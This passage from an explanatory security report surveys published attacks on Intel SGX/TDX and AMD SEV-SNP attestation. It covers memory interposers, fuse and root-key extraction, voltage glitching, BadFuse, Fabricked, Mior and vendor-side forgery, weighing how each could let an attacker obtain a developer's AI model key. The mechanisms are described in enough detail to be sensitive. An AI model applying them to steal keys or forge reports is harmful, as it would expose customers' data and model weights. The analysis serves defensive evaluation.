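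For example, suppose an enclave writes the number 5 to a certain address and the encrypted result is "Q7". It then writes 6 to the same address, and the result is "M2". When it writes 5 again, the result is again "Q7". An eavesdropper can't decrypt "Q7", but can see that the first and third values are the same. If the eavesdropper knows from the program's design that the first value had to be 5, they also know that the third is 5.

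When an enclave signs something, the signing program reads a long secret number a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to choose which entry to fetch from a small table. Although the table's contents aren't secret, the choice of entries must be, because an eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted form of each entry can recognise which ones the program fetches and reconstruct the secret number.

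That number, called *k*, is used for only one signature, but it is enough to reveal the permanent private key, *d*. In ECDSA, the signature scheme behind Intel's current reports, a signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

*s* × *k* = *z* + *r* × *d*,

where *z* is a hash of the signed message and all results are remainders after division by a fixed prime. Someone who sees only the signature has one equation with two unknowns. Someone who also knows *k* can solve it.

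With the prime 23, suppose that *r* = 9, *s* = 18, *z* = 4 and the eavesdropper has learned that *k* = 5. The left side is 90, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. Subtracting 4 shows that 9 × *d* must leave a remainder of 17. The only private key between 1 and 22 that fits is 7, because 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves a remainder of 17. Real keys are hundreds of bits long, but the calculation is still easy for a computer, so one signing operation is enough to recover the private key.

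### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. WireTap, the first of the two attacks, recovered the attestation key of Intel's quoting enclave from servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to the DDR5 memory in current servers.

According to a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), the TEE.fail team built its memory-tapping equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team recorded the digital signals with an outdated logic analyser that was never intended for DDR5 memory. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to steer the right data through the tapped memory module at the right moment.

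Chuang and colleagues attacked a 5th-generation Xeon Scalable server that Intel rated "UpToDate", meaning it was missing no security updates. They stole the PCK from the server's Provisioning Certification Enclave and used it to certify their own attestation keys, which had never been inside Intel's quoting enclave. SGX and TDX attestation both depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so the one stolen key was enough to forge both kinds of report. Accepting only TDX machines therefore doesn't protect a developer against a stolen PCK.

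The team then tried the forged reports on real systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX so that the people who assemble blocks of transactions can't exploit what they see. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also broke TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX.

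Nvidia's GPU attestation failed as a result, although nobody stole an Nvidia key. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running two dstack applications (a programming notebook host and a chat interface for a language model) without any TEE protection.

Tapping an enclave's memory can expose other keys besides attestation keys. Secret, a privacy-focused blockchain, shares one master key among the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that process its transactions. The researchers could have joined the network with a forged report, but instead they tapped the memory of a genuine Secret enclave. They extracted the private key it uses to receive secrets, then obtained the network's master key. The developer's servers could be vulnerable in the same way. If server 412 uses an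 elliptic-curve key to receive the model key, someone with a probe on that server may be able to recover the model key without forging a report.

### Intel's answer to the memory probes

In its reply to Chuang and colleagues, Intel maintains that SGX and TDX do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. It describes WireTap as specific to 3rd-generation Xeon machines with DDR4, and names the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

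Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption engine through microcode. New hardware could vary the encryption with every write, as the old desktop version did, but Intel discontinued that version partly because of its performance. Sakurai therefore considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

*Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Intel is ending development of SGX and promises security updates until the early 2030s. But a customer who has moved to TDX still depends on SGX's keys, because TDX machines use SGX enclaves to sign their reports.

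On the four-step scale, a PCK stolen with TEE.fail reaches one chip. Intel can revoke the key's certificate, as it did with the key behind the researchers' bot, but the method works on several generations of server processors, so an attacker can buy another machine and start again. This is a limited problem for owners of a well-guarded data centre, where an attacker would have to get to the servers. It is much worse for a relying party that accepts any genuine Intel chip, because the attacker can work undisturbed on a machine at home.

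### Root keys from a discontinued Celeron

Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, targeted the secrets at the bottom of Intel's key hierarchy. An update gives a chip a new Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), but nobody can replace the two root keys burned into its fuses.

On August 26, 2024, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor and that the root sealing key was "also compromised". According to heise online, the processor was a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued several years earlier. Intel did not dispute the extraction, so there was little reason to doubt it just because the US government had put Positive Technologies on an embargo list in 2021.

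Intel (2024) disputed the importance of Ermolov's key extraction. Ermolov had physical access to a machine that lacked current updates and that its manufacturer had not locked down properly. He relied on flaws that Intel had addressed, some of them dating back to 2017. The flaws existed on four low-power platforms, of which only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh supported SGX. They did not affect TDX. Most importantly, the extracted keys were still encrypted, and even someone who decrypted them could use them only for the system they came from.

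The need for physical access to an unpatched computer limits forgery less than it seems to, because customers can protect their own computers with updates but someone who wants to forge reports can buy an unpatched one. The PCK derives from the root provisioning key and the version numbers, so anyone with the decrypted root key could also calculate the PCK for a fully updated version.

The encryption of the keys was a much better argument. Lauverjat, whose company sold a product based on SGX, agreed in 2024 that the extracted values were useless without the Global Wrapping Key, the shared key built into the chips' circuitry. Lauverjat thought that reading this key directly from the silicon would be extremely expensive, and that a software flaw was the more realistic danger. If the wrapping key leaked, an attacker could forge Intel attestation, and updates would not protect root keys that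 someone had already copied.

### The fuse encryption key of 2025

In March 2025, Positive Technologies published *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*. The fuse encryption key's name makes it easy to confuse with the Global Wrapping Key, but it belongs to Intel's management engine, a small separate computer inside the chipset or processor. It protects the engine's own fused secrets, which are separate from the processor cores' SGX root keys.

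All chips of the same design share one fuse encryption key, so the researchers had to extract it only once for each of the two designs, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. They published both keys. They exploited a hardware flaw that let them overwrite part of a hidden key with known values and then test the rest. This let them guess the key one byte at a time, which takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts for a 16-byte key. Guessing the whole key at once would mean searching 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, which is far too many to try. Positive Technologies says firmware cannot repair the flaw because it is in the circuitry.

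Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) says that fully updated machines are safe if their manufacturers followed Intel's instructions for locking them down. But its list of potentially affected products is much longer than the 2024 list. It includes Intel's 100, 200 and 300 series chipsets and the C620 series, which Intel sold for Xeon servers.

The longer list is weak evidence against Intel's claim that the problem is confined to one old product line, because it concerns the management engine, and Positive Technologies demonstrated the extraction only on Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. The researchers argue that another flaw, from 2019, would expose the engine's secrets on more platforms, but they found it unreliable and did not build a working demonstration. Even if they had, the fuse encryption key would not have decrypted the SGX root keys of a Xeon processor. The 2025 report is good evidence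 that a key shared across a chip design can leak, but it doesn't show that anyone can forge attestation reports from current servers.

### The wrapping key and the limits of Gemini Lake

On March 31, 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. If he is right, the best argument in Intel's 2024 reply no longer holds for these chips, because the wrapping key decrypts the root keys he had already obtained.

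On April 8, Intel (2026) again pointed to physical access, old flaws and an improperly configured machine, and said the issue affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh. It lists the Pentium Silver series and the Celeron J and N series, with processor identification codes 706A1 and 706A8. Intel calls the extraction a claim and neither confirms nor denies it. It explains that the wrapping key decrypts a chip's own SGX key, but no longer argues, as it did in 2024, that encryption keeps the extracted root keys from being misused.

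Each Gemini Lake chip has its own root keys, so a thief with the wrapping key still has to extract the encrypted values from each chip they want to impersonate. But one chip is enough to forge reports, and the thief can choose which chip to buy. If the claim is correct, a relying party that receives a report from any Gemini Lake chip can't tell whether the chip's owner has its root key. The damage then reaches a whole processor generation, the third step on the scale.

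The evidence does not support the fourth step, that a stolen key reaches every Intel chip. Chips made from the same mask share a wrapping key, but Intel makes its Xeon processors from other masks, and nobody has shown the same extraction on a Xeon. Intel's claim that the failure is confined to one old line is therefore probably right, though customers have to take some of it on trust because Intel has never officially documented the wrapping key. Xeon processors may well use the same arrangement of fused secrets under a shared key, in which case a comparable flaw in a server chip would reach just as far among Xeons.

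Relying parties should not wait for Intel to revoke the affected processors. Lauverjat had expected Intel to do so automatically if their attestation ever failed completely. Instead, Intel described "informational changes" to its certificate service on its support forum. The service now refers to an updated security advisory for processors with the code 706A1. The post doesn't mention revocation or the second code from Intel's notice.

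The developer can easily close this gap. A PCK certificate contains the processor model, so the key server can reject all but the Xeon models the developer rents. It will also reject a Celeron if it accepts only TDX reports and checks that the model in the certificate supports TDX.

### Comparing the thefts for the 1,000 servers

How much a stolen key should worry the developer depends at least as much on the access an attacker needs and the effect of an update as on the key's reach.

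| Theft | What the attacker needs | Can an update stop new thefts? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Control of the host's software | Yes | Two Core generations; each stolen EPID key also cast doubt on its group |
| SGAxe (2020) | Control of the host's software | Yes | Several related generations; again with an effect on EPID groups |
| WireTap and TEE.fail (2025) | Control of the host's software and a probe on its memory | No | One chip for each stolen key; the method works on Xeons from the 3rd generation to Xeon 6 |
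| Gemini Lake (2024–2026) | Physical access to a poorly secured machine | Yes, according to Intel, but root keys already taken stay exposed | One generation, if the wrapping-key claim is correct |

TEE.fail has the smallest reach in the table, but it is the most serious for this developer. It works on the kind of server the developer rents, the stolen key belongs to a machine with a perfect rating, and Intel has no update for it. Gemini Lake has a wider reach, but a sensible acceptance rule can reject those chips without excluding any server the developer would use, because no one runs a large AI model on a Celeron.

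### DDRop forges reports without stealing a key

All the earlier attacks produced a key that Intel could, in principle, revoke. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how to obtain a false TDX report from a chip whose keys are still secret.

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, while the DDRop interposer makes the memory module silently discard data that the processor is trying to write. The old data stays in place and decrypts correctly when the processor reads it back. Server processors check that they can decrypt the data, but they don't check that it is the latest version, a guarantee cryptographers call freshness. Intel gave up freshness, along with the varying encryption, when it extended protection to large memories.

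TDX depends on encrypted tables that record which memory each virtual machine may use. Intel's trusted firmware, the TDX module, manages these tables and fills each new one with empty entries. If the interposer discards this write, the table keeps whatever the attacker previously left in that memory. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach memory that should be off limits, including the record of its own launch measurement.

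The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like and replaces its measurement with that of the developer's program. When the virtual machine requests a report, the TDX module supplies one with the false measurement, and Intel's enclave signs it as usual. The signature, the certificates and the chip's identity are genuine, so the developer's key server would send the model key to the attacker's software.

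A set of parts for the DDRop board costs $159 if the builder makes ten, not counting labour and development. An attacker who controls the host's software needs one short visit to install the board and can do the rest remotely. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks only read data. An older attack, Battering RAM, also interfered with memory, but only with DDR4. DDRop runs at the full speed of DDR5, whereas earlier DDR5 probes had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

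TDX has two protection modes, and the forged measurement works in both. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can also damage the records of other customers' virtual machines on the same server. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a victim's machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so if the attempts are independent, five are enough about 97% of the time. The researchers then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status showed no change. An attacker who did this to server 412 could read its users' prompts as well as the model weights. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents this tampering with other customers' machines.

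The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. They have since released the board designs and the attack code, so others can build the device without repeating the development work.

DDRop is a narrower threat to the developer than a stolen PCK. Someone with a PCK can sign reports on any computer for as long as the certificate remains valid, whereas a DDRop attacker must use a tampered server to produce each false report. A list of approved chips would therefore stop an outsider with their own server, but not a technician who can open server 412. Revoking that server's certificate would stop further forgeries from it, but someone would first have to find the board, because the signed report looks the same as one from an untampered server.

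## Judging how far a stolen AMD key reaches

To steal AMD's report-signing keys, a thief has to run their own code on the chip's security processor, a small Arm computer that derives the keys and has its own memory. Most of the attacks on Intel would not expose these keys, because they read secrets from the main processor's cache or memory. Researchers have found several ways to run code on the security processor since 2019, and AMD redesigned its keys after the first one.

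AMD sells its server processors under the name EPYC. The five generations relevant here are Naples, Rome, Milan, Genoa and Turin, and their core designs are called Zen 1 to Zen 5, in the same order.

### The permanent key of the first EPYC chips

When an EPYC server starts, a small program in the security processor's permanent memory loads AMD's firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature. This firmware then loads and checks other components, including the one that handles SEV. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found a flaw in how the firmware checks these components on Naples. The flaw let them load a modified SEV component, which they used to read and write the security processor's memory.

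The researchers used the attack to extract the static Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) from three AMD processors. They did not publish the keys. To prove they had them, they used the keys to sign the title of their paper, and anyone can check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

An attacker has to reprogram the flash chip to do this. Someone with physical access to the server can do it directly. An administrator can often do it remotely with the motherboard maker's update tool, because some makers either don't check who signed an update or let the owner turn that check off.

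AMD had already fixed the faulty check, but according to *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, a Naples chip still accepts old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable version. Only the program in permanent memory could reject it, and AMD cannot update that program. AMD told the researchers that it could instead change a fuse setting so that chips reject everything signed with the old key. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers, found that the latest updates still used the old key, and concluded that AMD had not taken this step.

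A new signing key would not have made stolen CEKs useless, because a chip's CEK never changes. Customers could not rely on the reported firmware version either, because the firmware reports its own version and an attacker's firmware can report any number. The researchers gave AMD the three keys so that it could revoke their certificates, but an attacker could still extract a key from another Naples chip.

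A cloud provider might want such a key to save money. Providers can fit more virtual machines on a server by storing identical pages of memory only once. SEV prevents this because it encrypts each machine's memory with a different key. With one stolen CEK, a dishonest provider could charge customers for SEV, leave it switched off and still pass the customers' checks. The provider could even use servers that don't support SEV.

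Each theft gave the attacker one chip's key, but every Naples chip had the same flaw. Buhren and colleagues concluded that SEV on Naples could not protect customers from an untrusted cloud provider and that no software update could fix this.

### AMD ties the key to the firmware version

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* also proposes a better design. The researchers assumed that firmware would always have bugs, so they wanted chips that could recover from them. They suggested deriving the signing key from both the fused secret and the firmware's version numbers. Each stage of the start-up process would receive only the secret it needed, and only the program in permanent memory would have access to the fused secret. A key stolen through old firmware would then not match the certificate for the new firmware.

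AMD adopted a similar design for SEV-SNP with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) and its hash chain. When AMD fixes an ordinary firmware flaw, it can now raise the version number, and customers can reject reports with the old one. For example, after researchers found a weak signature check in the processor's microcode loader, AMD shipped a fix that customers can confirm in the attestation report.

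The design requires that nobody obtain the root secret at the top of the chain. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* showed in 2021 that an attacker with physical access could obtain it.

### A momentary drop in voltage

Robert Buhren and Jean-Pierre Seifert wrote this second study with Hans Niklas Jacob and Thilo Krachenfels. They made the hardware miscalculate, so they did not need a bug in AMD's firmware.

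A processor makes errors if its supply voltage drops too low. A long drop crashes it, but a very short one may corrupt only a single step. The researchers timed a short drop to occur while the security processor was checking the public key it uses to verify firmware. If the error made the check pass, the security processor accepted the researchers' key instead of AMD's and would then run any firmware they signed.

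Almost every attempt failed, but a failure cost only a restart. The equipment, which cost about $42, made some 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. For each processor, the researchers spent about half an hour narrowing down the settings by hand and then got their first success within six hours. After further tuning, they measured the following rates:

| Processor | Successful attempts | Success rate | Average wait at 1,100 attempts an hour |
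|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Naples) | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% | 28 minutes |
| EPYC 7272 (Rome) | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% | 32 minutes |
| EPYC 72F3 (Milan) | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% | 42 minutes |

The waits are averages, and the successes came at irregular intervals, so an unlucky attacker might wait much longer. The rates for Rome and Milan are based on only six successes each. But the difference between half an hour and a whole night doesn't matter to an attacker who wants one key.

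The method worked on all three CPU generations that supported SEV at the time. On Rome, the researchers also revived a 2019 attack. They loaded SEV firmware that ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let the host read a protected virtual machine's memory.

### Why the stolen secret works for every version

The hash chain stops old firmware from calculating the keys of new firmware. The start-up program reads the version number from the firmware's header and trusts it because the signature covers the header. The voltage attack gets around the chain by making the chip accept the attacker's signing key, which lets the attacker write any version number in the header.

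In the squaring example from the list of AMD's keys, the versions ran from 0 to 7 and the root secret was 237. If an attacker labeled their own firmware as version 7, the start-up program would have no squaring steps to apply. It would give the firmware 237 itself, from which the attacker could compute every other seed. The result is the same on a real chip, where the highest version is 255. AMD issues a certificate for any permitted version of a genuine chip, so the relying party would find nothing wrong with a report signed by the matching key.

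To prevent this, the 2021 team proposed replacing the version number with a hash of the firmware's contents. The attacker's firmware would then result in a key that AMD had never certified. But every harmless update would also change the key, and server operators would lose a feature AMD offers them, which lets new firmware produce the keys of older versions. The team said it couldn't judge whether this was practical for AMD.

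AMD and the researchers disagreed publicly about how serious the attack was. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, Buhren replied that the paper described how to decrypt a virtual machine's memory without physical access to its server. Both sides were partly right. An attacker needs physical access to the chip whose key they steal, but not to the server they attack. The key can come from a chip they bought themselves.

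### MilanLaunchy and the fix that held

Shen and Qin's attack on Milan in 2026 needs no physical access. It combines two weaknesses, which they named MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

MilanLaunchy gets the attacker's code onto the security processor. Shen and Qin took Milan's early firmware apart and found that AMD had encrypted parts of it and signed the encrypted version. If someone changes the decryption key, AMD's signature stays valid because the encrypted file hasn't changed, but the file decrypts to something else.

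The result is normally gibberish. But an instruction for this processor is only 32 bits long, so an attacker who tries about 2<sup>32</sup> (four billion) keys, which takes a few minutes, can expect to find one that turns the beginning of the gibberish into a chosen instruction. Controlling two instructions would take about 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which is not feasible, but one is enough if it makes the processor jump to code the attacker has placed elsewhere.

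AMD added a check to stop people from tampering with the decryption key. The check depends on a secret that is the same in every Milan chip, so someone who extracts it from one chip can defeat the check on all of them. Naples chips did not have this weakness because AMD signed their decrypted firmware. Genoa and Turin chips also compare the decrypted firmware with a hash that AMD has signed.

AMD acknowledged the decryption flaw in a 2021 security bulletin but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin were the first to turn it into a working attack. To fix the flaw, AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number of the boot loader, the first component that the start-up program loads.

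Even after the fix, an attacker can still run code on a Milan server's security processor, because the flaw is in permanent memory and the attacker can put the old firmware back. But unlike an attacker who uses voltage drops, this one can't choose the version number, because the firmware still has the header AMD signed. The old firmware has the lowest version number, so the start-up program has already hashed the root secret down to the value for that version before the attacker's code runs.

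In the squaring example, an attacker limited to version 3 would have the seed 841 and could not work back to 721, the seed for version 4. Any report they signed would show an outdated boot loader, so the developer's key server would reject the report if it required a recent version. AMD's key design therefore worked as intended against MilanLaunchy alone.

### BadFuse and the missing write protection

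The root secret is still in the chip's fuses while the attacker's code is running. To stop such code from reading it, AMD has the start-up program switch off all reading of those fuses as soon as it has read the secret. Reading stays off until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin tried to read the fuses anyway and got only zeros.

But AMD had not blocked writing to the fuses that contain secrets. The firmware needs a way to blow some fuses after the chip leaves the factory, because a motherboard maker can permanently lock a processor to its own products. The researchers found that the same function could blow the secret fuses too. They could not tell whether the hardware lacks write protection or AMD had left it switched off.

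Shen and Qin showed two ways that writing to a secret can reveal it. One uses an undocumented group of fuses that can hold the fingerprint of a replacement signing key. If an attacker writes their own key's fingerprint there, the chip trusts that key ahead of AMD's. The attacker can then sign firmware, label it as version 255 and receive the root secret, as in the voltage attack.

The other way is to work out the secret one bit at a time. An intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown fuse for 1, so blowing a fuse turns a 0 into a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged. The attacker blows one fuse, restarts the server and looks at the low-version key that the chip now derives. If the key has changed, the bit was 0, and if not, it was 1. The secret has 256 bits, so the attacker has to do this 256 times.

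By the end, the attacker has turned every bit of the chip's secret into a 1, so the chip can no longer produce signatures that match AMD's certificates. But the attacker now knows the original secret and can still sign reports in the chip's name on any computer.

Milan has a feature that could have stopped the bit-by-bit method, but Shen and Qin found it switched off. AMD reserved extra fuses for error correction and a checksum over the root secret. With these switched on, a chip would detect that too many bits had changed and would not start.

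### Testing AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026, and BadFuse on April 8. On April 29, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on BadFuse, reasoning that the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a security brief from May 12, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. The brief doesn't mention BadFuse.

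BadFuse depends on another attack to get code onto the security processor, as AMD says. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on modern firmware, but the attacker decides which firmware the server runs and can go back to a version from before the fix.

More seriously, AMD's reply relies on the safeguard that BadFuse removes. After the 2021 fix, attackers could still run code on a Milan chip, but their keys would reveal the old firmware version. With the root secret, they can sign as the newest version, which hides the old firmware.

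AMD also cannot treat this attack as physical and therefore out of scope, as it did with the memory probes of 2025. Shen and Qin changed the firmware through the server's management controller, a small built-in computer that administrators use for remote maintenance. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from such administrators.

AMD treated another report from Shen differently. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns an attack that runs code on the security processor but requires physical access. AMD said this was outside its threat model but still released mitigations for Milan, Genoa and Turin.

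The most likely reason for the difference is that AMD has no good fix for BadFuse on existing chips. New firmware can't help if the attacker reinstalls the old version. Milan has fuses for revoking signing keys, so AMD might be able to make the chips reject old firmware, but a hostile administrator would not install that update. The update also wouldn't protect any secret that someone had already extracted. AMD could reasonably have answered that it could not repair Milan. Its answer that no action was necessary is much harder to defend, because it could at least have warned customers that a report from a Milan chip no longer protects them against the server's administrator.

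*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an outside primer on the technology, attributes the attack to firmware flaws, not to a weakness in how AMD derives the keys. It considers the initial flaw patched but still treats the extraction as a real example of the risk of making everything depend on one trusted component. It concludes that the VCEK is only as strong as the hardware and firmware around it.

### One chip per theft, but a whole generation at risk

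Each of these thefts yields one chip's secrets but casts doubt on every chip of the same generation.

| Generation | What researchers extracted | Access they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Naples | The CEK | Control of the host's firmware (2019) or physical access (2021) |
| Rome | The CEK | Physical access (2021) |
| Milan | The CEK and the VCEK root secret | Physical access (2021) or, for the root secret, control of the host's firmware (2026) |
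| Genoa and Turin | Neither, in these studies | Not applicable |

The Milan row matters most for a deployment that requires SEV-SNP, because Naples and Rome don't support it. Suppose the developer's 1,000 servers have Milan processors. An administrator at the cloud provider could extract the root secret of server 412 and forge reports for it on a laptop. The reports would contain the right chip identifier, so a list of approved chips would not stop them. If the key server accepts any Milan chip, an outsider could do the same with a second-hand one. Requiring newer firmware wouldn't fix this, so the developer would have to refuse Milan chips altogether.

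The damage could also spread beyond one Milan chip if the cloud provider uses a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), a signing key that its machines share. The VCEK protects the VLEK on its way into the chip, so an insider with one chip's root secret might be able to decrypt the VLEK and sign as any of that provider's Milan machines, though Shen and Qin did not demonstrate this.

Milan's flawed start-up program is also in AMD's Threadripper PRO 5000 WX processors for workstations. These chips have no VCEK, so there are no attestation reports to forge. But a dishonest supplier could use MilanLaunchy to hide malicious firmware in a machine before selling it.

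Genoa and Turin may be less safe from BadFuse than the table might suggest. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on them, but BadFuse can start from any method of running code on the security processor. Shen and Qin experimented on a Milan processor, the EPYC 7413, and do not establish whether the newer chips protect their secret fuses from writing. If the chips don't, a future firmware flaw on Genoa or Turin could expose a chip's root secret instead of just the key for one old firmware version. The physical attack that AMD mitigated on both generations might already be enough, unless the chips block rollback to older firmware. AMD has published nothing about how it protects the root secret, so outsiders can't settle the question from its documents.

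### Fabricked makes a genuine key sign a false report

An attacker who can get a genuine chip to sign false information doesn't need AMD's keys. DDRop did this to Intel's TDX with a circuit board on the memory module. Two attacks from 2026 did the same on AMD servers without anyone opening the case.

Both target the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it. SEV-SNP uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of protected virtual machines and out of the security processor's own records about them. The table is in main memory, and the security processor fills it in when SEV-SNP starts.

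In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found a way to stop the entries from arriving. An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon, and a network called the Infinity Fabric carries data between them. Routing rules determine whether a read or write goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The security processor sets the rules for memory, and the researchers could not change those. The rules for devices come from the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD tells customers not to trust.

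This division is unsafe even though SEV-SNP doesn't keep anything important on devices. The researchers found that if an address matches both kinds of rule, the fabric follows the one for devices, so malicious start-up firmware can claim addresses that belong to main memory. When the security processor writes the table's first entries, the fabric sends them to a device address, and the real table stays full of zeros.

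With the table in this state, the hypervisor can reach memory that should be off limits. Schlüter and colleagues used this access to forge attestation reports and to switch a customer's running virtual machine into debug mode. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked needs no physical access and succeeds every time. The researchers told AMD about the attack in August 2025, eight months before making it public.

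### Mior finds another way to the same table

Mior, which a team at ETH Zurich published in November 2026, also diverts the security processor's writes, but through a separate flaw that AMD's fix for Fabricked did not address. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team sent the writes to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. It chose a graphics card because it believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. SEV-SNP then started without an error, but part of the real table was missing, including the entry that protects the table itself.

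The team started a malicious virtual machine and copied the measurement of a harmless one into its records. When the malicious machine requested a report, the security processor signed one that described the harmless software. In the developer's case, the attacker would copy the measurement of the developer's program and receive the model key.

In a separate test, the team enabled debugging on a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, then read and changed the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. Someone who did this on server 412 would not need a false report.

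Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card. A server for large AI models already has several such devices. The team tested one Turin processor, the EPYC 9135. The team thinks Milan and Genoa may also be vulnerable but had no suitable machines to test this on.

Neither attack involves a stolen key, so revoking one would be the wrong response. As with DDRop, the attacker must produce each false report on a server they control, so a list of approved chips would stop an outsider but not the administrator of server 412.

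AMD can fix these flaws with new firmware. If it also raises the version number, the developer should be able to reject Genoa and Turin machines that lack the fix. On Milan, an attacker who has the root secret can falsely claim to have installed it. The Hacker News reports that AMD's new SEV firmware for Mior dates from August 12, 2026, but that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. The makers then have to turn it into updates for their own products, and the cloud provider has to install those updates on all 1,000 servers before the developer can insist on the new version.

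## Working out what the vendor itself could forge

A chip vendor, or a thief who has its signing keys, could forge a valid report for any enclave that relies on the vendor's chips. They wouldn't need to attack a chip, as the thieves described so far did to get that chip's key. The forger only has to copy the enclave's measurement into the report, so the forgery works no matter who wrote the enclave or how carefully. The evidence for this comes from the vendors' designs and from researchers' experiments, not from a known case of a vendor forging a report.

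According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, customers who use the technology have to trust AMD to keep its root keys secure and to issue authentic certificates.

The vendor could forge an attestation in four ways. It could certify a key that no chip contains, sign altered firmware, sign false verification data, or calculate a real chip's key from a secret it kept at the factory.

### Certifying a key that no chip contains

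A relying party can't look inside a chip, so its only evidence that a private key is in AMD hardware is AMD's certificate for the matching public key. The simplest forgery is therefore for AMD to certify a key that somebody generated on a laptop.

AMD's certificate lists a chip's identity and firmware versions, and the relying party checks that both match the report. The forger writes the same values in the certificate and the report, then signs the report with the laptop's key. Intel's chain has one more link. The forger uses a first key in place of the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to certify a second key as one generated by Intel's quoting enclave, then signs the report with the second key, and neither the enclave nor the chip has to exist.

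An intermediate key is enough for the vendor to carry out the forgery, so its root key can stay locked away. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to certify the intermediate keys. Those intermediate keys can't be as isolated, because AMD's service issues a new certificate whenever a customer asks for one, and Intel also issues PCK certificates on request through a public web interface. Both companies must therefore keep their intermediate keys within reach of an online service, although neither describes the arrangement in detail.

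A hardware security module stops a thief from copying a key, but an intruder who controls the signing service may still be able to have the module sign something. Intel's PCK certificates last about seven years, so a certificate forged during an hour of access could work for years.

Each AMD intermediate key covers a whole processor generation. Intel has two, one for all its single-processor machines and one for all its multi-processor machines. A forger with one of these keys can forge attestations in the name of any chip it covers, including one that AMD or Intel never made.

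A false certificate doesn't let anyone read a running enclave's memory, with one exception. The owner of an SEV-SNP virtual machine can appoint a migration agent, a second virtual machine that supervises the first one's moves between servers and receives the key to its exported memory. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* describes how an attacker could use a forged report to get a malicious agent accepted and then decrypt that memory.

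The forgery leaves behind a certificate that can expose it. A chip derives the same key whenever it runs the same firmware versions, so AMD should certify only one public key for each chip and set of versions. Two certificates with different keys for the same chip and versions would prove a forgery.

To help guard against a thief, the developer can have the key server request the chip's certificate from AMD instead of accepting whatever certificate arrives with the report. A thief who has the signing key but doesn't control AMD's service can't make it return a forged certificate. Intel's service can also look up a certificate by a machine's identifier. But if Intel doesn't store a multi-processor server's platform keys, the request has to include the server's manifest, which the cloud provider would have to supply.

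The check doesn't protect against the vendor, which could return the forged certificate to this one customer. Unless vendors publish every certificate in a public log, the developer may hold the only copy of the evidence of the forgery.

An attacker can forge attestations without a vendor key if the relying party doesn't make sure the root certificate is really the vendor's. *AMD SEV-SNP* warns that verification software needs its own built-in copy of AMD's root certificate, because if the software downloads the root each time, someone on the network could substitute their own.

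### Signing altered firmware with a normal version number

AMD ties each report-signing key to the version number of the firmware, not to the firmware's contents. If AMD signed altered firmware and gave it the current version number, the chip would derive its usual key, and AMD's existing certificate would match. Altered firmware doesn't change a virtual machine's measurement either, as *One Glitch to Rule Them All* points out, so the relying party's checks would all succeed.

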